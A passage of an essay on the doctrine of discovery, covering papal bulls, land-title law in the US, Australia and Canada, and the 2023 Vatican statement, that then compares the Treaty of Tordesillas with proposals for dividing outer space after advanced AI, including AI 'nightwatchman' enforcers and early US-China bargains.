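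Ginsburg cited the doctrine of discovery in her first footnote to explain how the original states came to hold the sole right to buy Indian land. Joseph Heath, general counsel of the Onondaga Nation, argues on the website Doctrine of Discovery that the footnote exposes the real basis of the ruling. That seems too strong, because her argument about delay doesn't depend on the doctrine, but the footnote does show that the Court still treated the doctrine as ordinary law in 2005. The argument about delay has probably done more harm to later claims, because federal courts used it over the next seven years to dismiss land cases brought by the Cayuga, the Oneida and the Onondaga.

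### Australia and Canada

Australian courts long treated the country as if nobody had owned land there before the British came. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people from the Torres Strait challenged this, and the High Court agreed with them by six votes to one. The judges held that the Crown had gained only an underlying title, and that the islanders kept native title under their own laws and customs unless a government had validly ended it. They did not allow a challenge to the Crown's sovereignty, much as Marshall had held that his court could not question conquest.

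In March 2025, the High Court went further, holding in *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* that the Australian constitution protects native title as property. The federal government may therefore owe compensation for ending native title in the Northern Territory decades ago. The US Supreme Court had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Tee-Hit-Ton*.

Canadian law was at first closer to the American position. In 1888 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, described Indian title as a right of use that depended on the sovereign's goodwill. The Supreme Court of Canada moved away from this view in 1973, and since 1982 the constitution has protected Aboriginal rights. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v British Columbia* (2014), the court for the first time declared Aboriginal title to a specific area, of about 1,750 square kilometres. The judges wrote that the idea of ownerless land had never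 applied in Canada, but they left the Crown with an underlying title to all the land. They did not explain how the Crown had acquired that title from people who already owned the land.

| | United States | Australia | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying title | Federal or state government | Crown | Crown |
| What Native peoples keep | Right of occupancy | Native title, under their own laws and customs | Aboriginal title, including the right to decide how to use the land |
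| Sale to a private buyer | Only with federal consent | No | No |
| Payment if the government takes it | Only if Congress had recognised the title | Usually, for acts since 1975; sometimes for earlier ones | Usually, and the government must also justify taking it |

### Are the bulls the root of the doctrine?

In *The Doctrine of Discovery* (2019), Robert Miller, a law professor and citizen of the Eastern Shawnee Tribe, makes the best-known case that Spain, Portugal, England and the Church developed the doctrine together, mainly in the fifteenth century. He argues that Chief Justice John Marshall later gave its clearest statement, in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). Miller counts at least 44 Canadian decisions and at least ten Australian ones, including *Mabo*, that cite *Johnson*. He repeats the main argument in *The International Law of Colonialism* (2026).

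Miller divides the doctrine into ten elements, including Christianity, first discovery, actual possession, the sole right to buy, and conquest. He credits England with adding the requirement of possession in the 1570s. But Alexander had already made actual possession the test for rival claims in 1493, which supports Miller's argument. Miller is wrong that the pope gave Portugal the lands east of the line. His list is also so broad that some part of it would fit almost any colony.

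Cavedon rejects the link to English colonisation. English writers attacked the bull instead of relying on it. Richard Hakluyt, who promoted settlement in America, called it a "most unreasonable and injurious donation" in 1584, and one of Elizabeth's ministers told the Spanish ambassador that the pope had no right to divide the world.

According to Cavedon, American judges connected the bulls to the doctrine of discovery much later. In 1826 Tennessee's highest court wrote that Protestant kings had taken over the pope's claim to dispose of non-Christian lands. It relied on the bulls again in 1835, although one of its judges, Nathan Green, objected that English monarchs had never accepted them. John Catron, who wrote the 1835 opinion, joined the US Supreme Court two years later and cited the 1826 case there. If Cavedon is right, the activists who burned a copy of *Inter caetera* at a protest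 camp in North Dakota in 2016 were repeating a mistake that American courts had made.

Providence (2021), a Christian magazine, also names Marshall as the doctrine's immediate source. The historian Joshua Jeffers takes a middle position in the National Catholic Reporter. He thinks the doctrine began with the Vatican's attempt to prevent a war between Spain and Portugal, but its meaning kept changing to suit the colonisers, with a turning point in 1823.

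In *The Historicity of the Doctrine of Discovery in New Zealand's Colonisation*, Moon (2022) argues that the bull had no part in Britain's decision to colonise New Zealand. The government told James Cook in 1768 to take possession of inhabited places only with the inhabitants' consent. In 1839 it told William Hobson to obtain Māori consent to British sovereignty, which led to the Treaty of Waitangi. Moon is convincing about the bull but goes too far in ruling out discovery altogether. In May 1840 Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the South Island by right of discovery, and New Zealand judges were citing *Johnson* by 1847.

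Cavedon's evidence is strong on the narrow question of legal authority, because Marshall's rule did not depend on anything a pope had granted. Miller has a better case about the underlying assumption, because both popes and Protestant kings treated land as open to claim when no Christian ruler held it, and the bulls are an early and influential statement of that view.

### Claims to the Falklands and Antarctica

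Some modern governments cite the division of 1493–1494 directly. Argentina's foreign ministry traces its claim to the Falkland Islands (Malvinas) to the bulls and the Treaty of Tordesillas, which placed the islands, at about 59° W, on Spain's side. Argentina and Chile have also argued that they inherited Spain's rights in Antarctica, since the line ran to the south pole. If the line is placed at 46½° W, Chile's claim, from 53° to 90° W, lies wholly on Spain's side, but more than two-fifths of Argentina's, from 25° to 74° W, lies on Portugal's. Britain, which claims much of the same area, was never a party to the treaty. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 leaves all such claims undecided. Arbitrators have given old discoveries little weight unless the state claiming them went on to govern the territory. In 1928 the United States, as Spain's successor in the Philippines, lost the island of Palmas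 to the Netherlands because the Dutch had exercised authority there.

### The joint statement of 30 March 2023

For decades, Indigenous groups had been asking the Vatican to disown the bulls. Several Protestant churches had already repudiated the doctrine, beginning with the Episcopal Church in 2009. When Pope Francis visited Canada in July 2022 to apologise for abuse in Church-run residential schools, protesters at a Mass in Quebec unfurled a banner reading "Rescind the Doctrine".

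In 2023, the Vatican's departments for culture and education and for human development issued the *Joint Statement on the "Doctrine of Discovery"*. It describes discovery as a legal concept that colonial powers had debated since the sixteenth century and that courts developed in the nineteenth. It names the bulls *Dum diversas*, *Romanus pontifex* and *Inter caetera*, and attributes the link between them and the doctrine to "certain scholars".

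In its 2023 statement, the Vatican said that the doctrine of discovery "is not part of the teaching of the Catholic Church" and that the bulls were political documents of their time, never expressions of the faith. It admitted that the bulls "did not adequately reflect the equal dignity and rights of indigenous peoples" and that Church authorities had sometimes failed to oppose the immoral acts that followed, and it asked for pardon. It said the Church repudiates all "concepts that fail to recognize the inherent human rights of indigenous peoples", including the doctrine of discovery.

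The Vatican statement of 2023 quoted Paul III's *Sublimis Deus* on the Indians' freedom and property to show that popes had defended Indigenous peoples' rights before. It also supported the principles of the United Nations declaration on the rights of Indigenous peoples.

The statement's least convincing claim is that colonial powers "manipulated" the contents of the bulls for political purposes. Portugal and Castile certainly used the bulls politically, and had probably supplied much of the wording. But they did not have to distort the text to justify conquest, since Nicholas V had expressly authorised it.

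### Why critics wanted a revocation

Many campaigners had asked the Vatican to formally revoke the bulls, but it did not revoke any. Alexander himself had cancelled earlier popes' grants in *Dudum siquidem*, so campaigners could reasonably ask Francis to cancel Alexander's.

The Church answered that there was nothing left to revoke. In 2010 its mission to the United Nations had called *Inter caetera* a "historical remnant" and argued that the Treaty of Tordesillas and *Sublimis Deus* had already overridden it. The bull has no force today, but the argument is poor history. Neither the treaty nor Paul III, who issued *Sublimis Deus*, cancelled the donation, and Spain was still citing it in 1680. A formal revocation now would be symbolic, though the 2023 statement is largely symbolic too.

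Some conservative Catholics thought the Vatican had conceded too much. The Daily Compass' *Doctrine of Discovery* (2023) objected to treating all cultures as equal and argued that this contradicted John Paul II and Benedict XVI on evangelisation.

### What the statement can change in law

The statement does not bind any national court. American judges apply the doctrine because Marshall adopted it, and he said that courts could not question it even if the original claim was unjust. Heath argued in 2017 that revoking the bull would cast doubt on federal Indian law because the English had "adopted" the bull, but this is unlikely because American judges rely on Marshall's ruling. Only the Supreme Court can overrule *Johnson* or *Tee-Hit-Ton*, although Congress can recognise a tribe's title or return land by statute. Advocates can still use the statement to persuade legislators and judges, some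 of whose predecessors wrongly cited the pope as their authority.

A government can also reject the doctrine without changing who owns land. In 2021 the Canadian parliament described the doctrines of discovery and ownerless land as racist and legally invalid in the preamble to a law on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, but the Crown kept its underlying title to the land. In June 2024 the Catholic bishops of the United States apologised for the Church's part in harming Indigenous communities and again rejected the doctrine, but this also had no legal effect.

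The most active disputes are now in Canada, over land that governments have sold to private owners. In August 2025 a judge in British Columbia ruled that the Cowichan Tribes hold Aboriginal title to an area in the city of Richmond that includes private land, and that the Crown had unjustifiably infringed that title by granting private titles there. The Cowichan had not asked the court to cancel the private titles. In June 2026 the judge refused to reopen the case for the area's largest landowner, Montrose Properties, which argued that it had been unfairly left out of the trial (Powless, 2026, *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*).

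The Supreme Court of Canada has not yet settled whether Aboriginal title can prevail over private ownership. On 28 May 2026 it declined, without giving reasons, to hear an appeal in a claim by the Wolastoqey First Nations of New Brunswick. St.Pierre (2026), in *Supreme Court silence leaves questions lingering over Aboriginal title and private property*, notes that lower courts increasingly face the question. In October the court agreed to hear a First Nation's claim to part of Nootka Island, off Vancouver Island, according to The Canadian Press' *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal of First Nation's Nootka Island claim* (2026). Spain seized British ships there in 1789 because it considered the whole coast its own.

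## What the case shows about dividing space in advance

Some people who think about the future of AI cite the Treaty of Tordesillas as a warning about outer space. Castile and Portugal agreed on their line fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, when neither knew that a continent lay across the Atlantic. Advanced AI could put a few rulers or company heads in a similar position, able to reach vast new territory and with good reasons to settle its ownership quickly. People who make the comparison fear that these leaders would decide as quickly and with as little knowledge, and that later generations would be unable in practice to reverse the decision, an outcome they call lock-in.

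They suggest drafting principles now, because negotiators in a hurry tend to borrow from existing texts, as the commissioners of 1494 did when they took most of their enforcement terms from the treaty of 1479. They also suggest agreeing early to rule out a few futures that nearly everyone would reject, such as rule by an immortal dictator, even while people disagree about what to aim for.

### Why anyone would divide space so soon

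The worry depends on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so that technology might advance by a century in less than a decade. It could produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why the first country or company to expand into space could then keep its lead. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

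Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and the asteroids and other planets hold far more of many materials that are scarce on Earth. A country that took these resources first could come to dominate the others without attacking them or even making them poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Russia. Its territory grew about fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and it still owes much of its power to that land.

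Beyond the solar system, they count about 10 billion galaxies within reach. Launching a one-kilogram probe towards each at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output, although many would travel for billions of years. Each probe would carry the information and machinery to start a settlement. Star systems seem easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settled one first could hold it indefinitely.

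Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) calls the likely default "seizers keepers", because governments have not seriously discussed any other rule for space on this scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like governments to restrict large claims inside the solar system, perhaps only once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. They also propose requiring broad international consent for any mission to other stars.

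### Plan A

The most detailed plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group makes forecasts, but it offers this scenario as a recommendation. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how this would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips. They track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then let AI improve at the same pace in both countries, pause at about the level of the most capable people, and use these systems to work on making AI safe. Other countries follow the same rules in return for a share of the benefits. Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and thinks the plan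 could work without them because they cannot do much with AI.

In the scenario, superintelligent AI systems help governments after 2040 to decide what to do with space. Its epilogue and a supplement on space governance sketch one possible answer, in which everyone receives a share of the resources and can sell it. The supplement also considers making people wait before they sell, and releasing space in stages, for example a tenth at once, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium. Owners would not be allowed to practise slavery or torture. According to Alexander, the group kept all this out of the main text because it feared that the idea of auctioning galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

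### Objections to fixed shares

If people can sell their shares, those who are rich when superintelligence arrives can buy them, and the wealth distribution of one decade could become permanent. The epilogue accepts this because even the poorest would be rich by today's standards. Critics reply that resources in space would buy more than luxuries. Energy could keep a mind running, so a person with one galaxy might live only a thousandth as long as a person with a thousand. They also expect people who see a permanent division coming to grab what they can beforehand and resist safety measures that slow them down.

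The sales have a recent precedent. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which mostly defends early agreements, cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small number of insiders ended up with the wealth. Governments could prevent a repeat by forbidding the sale of shares in space, as many now forbid the sale of organs. They could also allocate only the nearest thousand light-years now and decide on each more distant shell later.

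Another objection is that if the United States and China divided space between them and used AI to enforce the bargain, a dictator could permanently rule a large part of the universe and far more people than have ever lived. Forethought answers that two systems are better than one because people can compare them and the two can compete and trade. This is a good argument against letting one power take everything, but it does not help anyone who lives in the worse half. The treaty of 1494 likewise left the people in each zone with less hope of a European ally.

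*On owning galaxies* raises a more radical objection. It dismisses the idea that people will be able to exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies, because property rights will probably not survive superintelligence and human extinction would be a less surprising outcome. The history offers some support, since the peoples of the Caribbean owned their land by any standard Vitoria accepted, and this did not protect them from newcomers with better weapons.

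### What space law forbids now

Dividing space between countries would be illegal today. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, as published by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, space is not subject to "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. All states may explore and use space, with free access to every part of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Article IV, as Defense Daily summarises it, bars states from putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on any celestial body, and from building military bases or testing weapons on one. The treaty came into force on 10 October 1967, and the United States and China both belong to it.

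The governments that made this treaty in 1967 also acted early and knew very little, since nobody had yet landed on the Moon. But they agreed that no country could own any part of outer space, whereas the commissioners at Tordesillas had divided all undiscovered lands between Castile and Portugal in advance. The 1967 agreement has lasted almost sixty years, so an early settlement made in ignorance does not have to divide the territory.

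However, the treaty of 1967 leaves unclear whether a company may own what it digs up. In 2015 the United States gave its businesses the right to extract resources in space, as the Stimson Center notes, although governments answer under international law for what their companies do there. The treaty names the Moon repeatedly, so the Stimson Center goes too far when it adds that no treaty in force governs activities there. Defenders of the American law compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea. That comparison works for a few tonnes of rock but is much less convincing when a company takes a whole asteroid apart.

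Negotiations on these questions are slow. Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026) reports that the UN committee on outer space planned six extra meetings, the first on 24 September 2026. The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) says that activity in space is outpacing the rules and that the cooperation needed to write new ones has declined since the first space race.

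Any country can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. Two governments strong enough to divide space could probably leave the treaty first or agree to reinterpret it, much as Castile and Portugal agreed in 1494 to move the pope's line without asking him.

### The two divisions compared

People who cite Tordesillas conclude that powerful parties can divide unknown territory very quickly and that they can do it badly. The rest of the comparison is inferred from the history.

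| | Treaty of 1494 | Space under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two crowns | The United States and China set the rules for AI; AI systems later help governments to divide space |
| What they know | Some Caribbean islands and the African coast | Where the galaxies are, but little about what they hold or what people will want from them |
| Finding the boundary | Nobody could measure longitude at sea | Astronomers can list galaxies one by one |
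| Who has no real say | The inhabitants and all other crowns | Most countries, future people and perhaps digital minds |
| Enforcement | Oaths, papal penalties and a fine that nobody could collect | Inspections at first, then possibly an AI system on every probe |
| Changing the terms | Meant to last forever, but the crowns later sold claims and cancelled the line | Possibly release in stages, with rules that AI enforcers can update |

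The closest match is that two rivals settle the main terms, mostly to avoid losing to each other, and everyone else has to live with the result. Plan A is more generous, since it would give other countries part of the gains and every person a share of space. But the two powers would be choosing to give these, and the recipients' near-votes would not be enough to force them to.

### Did the line of 1494 lock anything in?

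The line was fairly easy to disregard. Charles V sold his claim to the Moluccas in 1529 without settling where the line ran, Portuguese colonists settled west of it in Brazil, and the two crowns abandoned it in 1750, though they revived it from 1761 to 1777. Other European rulers had not agreed to it, and Henry VII of England authorised Cabot's voyage only two years after the treaty.

Other things outlasted the line. More than 200 million people in Brazil speak Portuguese today, and most of their neighbours speak Spanish. The native population of Hispaniola never recovered from its collapse before 1514. The crowns gave up the line after 256 years, but by then generations of people had lived their whole lives under it.

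The treaty probably helped make Brazil Portuguese-speaking, since Castile never pressed Pinzón's earlier claim to part of the coast. But people speak Portuguese in Manaus and Cuiabá, far inside Spain's zone, because Portuguese settlers, soldiers and missionaries went there despite the treaty.

The lasting effects came more from conquest and settlement than from the treaty's wording. If the same holds in space, who launches first and what they take will matter more than how carefully anyone drafts legal titles. That supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for controlling missions to other stars before anyone decides who owns those stars. It also weakens the simplest version of the warning, in which two powers sign a bad treaty and everyone is stuck with it.

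### What would be different in space

The line of 1494 was weak partly because nobody could find it. Galaxies would be easier to locate, since astronomers already know the direction and rough distance of millions of them, and a treaty could assign each one by name. Two governments would not have to agree on a starting point for measurement, as Spain and Portugal did when they quarrelled over which Cape Verde island to use. They could still badly misjudge what they were dividing, because nobody knows which resources an advanced civilisation would want most. Castile made a similar mistake if it thought it was giving up empty sea.

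Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and if none is within reach, dividing space would avoid the worst consequence of the Iberian division. But people would later be born into zones they had not agreed to. *How to Make the Future Better* predicts that almost all future beings will be digital, since digital beings can copy themselves quickly and live where humans cannot. The rights that governments give AI systems in the next few decades could therefore affect most of the population of space, much as decisions in Rome and Tordesillas affected people who had never heard of either place.

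The third difference makes a bad agreement harder to correct. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, other European powers had their own ships and could challenge the division, as French, Dutch and English traders did near the mouth of the Amazon. Under Plan A, no other country would have the chips to build a rival superintelligence, so outsiders could object to the division but would have no way to break it. They might be even weaker in a world that AI-empowered leaders controlled without such a plan.

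### An AI guard on every probe

News travelled too slowly for Castile and Portugal to police distant places. The Spanish garrison on Tidore, for example, fought on for six months after the sale of 1529. In space the delays would be far longer. If settlers in the Andromeda galaxy broke an agreement, Earth would not find out for about two and a half million years, and any response would take at least as long to arrive.

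Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a solution the Plan A supplement mentions in passing. Every probe that left the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The AI would remain stronger than anyone in the settlement the probe founded. It would check large industrial sites and computers for forbidden activities and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the AI on board.

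Only a few activities would be forbidden. Settlers could not seize what belonged to others, waste whole stars in a race to claim more territory, create suffering on an enormous scale, or try anything that might destroy the universe, which some theories in physics do not rule out. Otherwise they would govern themselves. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between distant settlements, which would have no other way to check whether a partner was keeping the agreement.

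Forethought admits that this would be a lock-in event. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, but dangerous people could rewrite one that was too easy to change. If every nightwatchman had the same fault, every settlement would be at risk at once. Using many different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was defective. Forethought would probably oppose the idea unless engineers could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the universe's expansion had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another.

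Spain and Portugal were able to correct a bad boundary in 1750 because loose enforcement had let thousands of Portuguese settle beyond it. If a nightwatchman had enforced the line, there would have been no town at Cuiabá to recognise, and the mistaken boundary would have stayed in place unless both sides agreed to move it.

But raiders from São Paulo used the same freedom to carry off Guaraní from the missions. An enforcer that only kept Portuguese subjects on their side of the line would have protected the Guaraní from these raids, though it would have left them under Spain. The case for a nightwatchman therefore depends on which rules it enforces. An AI that protects people from slavery and torture would have prevented much of the worst harm of the conquests, while one that only protects boundaries would have defended each crown's right to conquer on its own side.

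### The case for agreeing early

Two rivals may be able to reach a deal only while neither knows who will win. Forethought's paper on early deals gives an example. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of winning a race for superintelligence. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If they agree to share, each will have 5,000.

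The paper assumes that both sides have logarithmic utility, meaning that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. For a side with a chance *p* of winning, the race is then worth as much as a guaranteed 10,000 to the power *p*. At even odds this is 100 units, while an even split gives each side 5,000, or fifty times as much. The gain from splitting shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

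| Favourite's chance of winning | What the race is worth to the favourite | What it is worth to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |

A power should accept an even split until it thinks its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent. Above that, it will demand more than half, and once it is certain of winning, it has no reason to share.

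These gains come from both sides' dislike of risk. The exchange of 1494 could have appealed to Castile and Portugal for a different reason, because they had different guesses about the chance of finding land. The gains also depend heavily on how much each side is assumed to value additional units. For a leader who values the last unit as much as the first, the race at even odds is worth 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the split. A ruler set on spreading one ideology across the universe might value units this way.

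An early bargain would also reduce the incentive to race, since neither side would be trying to take everything. The history supports this up to a point. The crowns agreed in 1494, when neither knew what lay on its side, but failed to agree in 1524, when each delegation knew which measurements would win it the Moluccas.

Enforcement is the hard part, since a power that gained a decisive lead could break its promise. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so that each could still punish the other for cheating. They could also build AI systems that carry out the agreement even against their makers' wishes, or jointly create an impartial military force under AI control. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture would work, but nobody has tested these methods, and a government might not trust them in a crisis.

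Forethought argues in general for such deals on the grounds that everyone who signs is better off by their own standards "and nobody else is hurt". The Treaty of Tordesillas shows how easily the second condition can fail. Both crowns expected to gain, and probably did, by recognising each other's right to conquer people who had no part in the talks. An early agreement about space would need some protection for outsiders before its benefit to the signatories could count strongly in its favour.

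### The case for waiting

People may also agree to things early that they would refuse after more thought. *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends delaying major decisions about space, and having any major new law or institution expire unless later people renew it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

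A more practical example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later, which took effect four years after that. The temporary terms made it easier for other countries to join an American-led project. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 also allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth.

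The commissioners of 1494 divided undiscovered lands forever. If they had settled only the claims to the islands Columbus had found, the crowns could have dealt with Brazil and the Moluccas once they knew what was there. The crowns might then have fought over those places, but the line did not prevent fighting in the Moluccas either.

Waiting fifty years would hardly matter to a journey of billions of years, but someone else might not wait. A pause therefore needs its own early agreement, though a much simpler one than an agreement to divide space, because the parties only have to promise not to launch. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests adding a clause to any new space treaty requiring international consent for travel beyond the solar system. It says the clause would probably meet little resistance, because hardly anyone in government thinks such travel is close.

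Forethought's paper on early deals points out that if both sides know when a temporary agreement will end, they may spend its last years racing for a better bargaining position. Spain behaved similarly in 1524, when it refused to extend the talks near Badajoz while its fleet was waiting to sail. A ban on launches would be safer if it stayed in force after each review until the parties agreed to change it. Any party that preferred the ban could then veto a change, but a later generation could still lift the ban, whereas it could not call back a probe travelling at nearly the speed of light.
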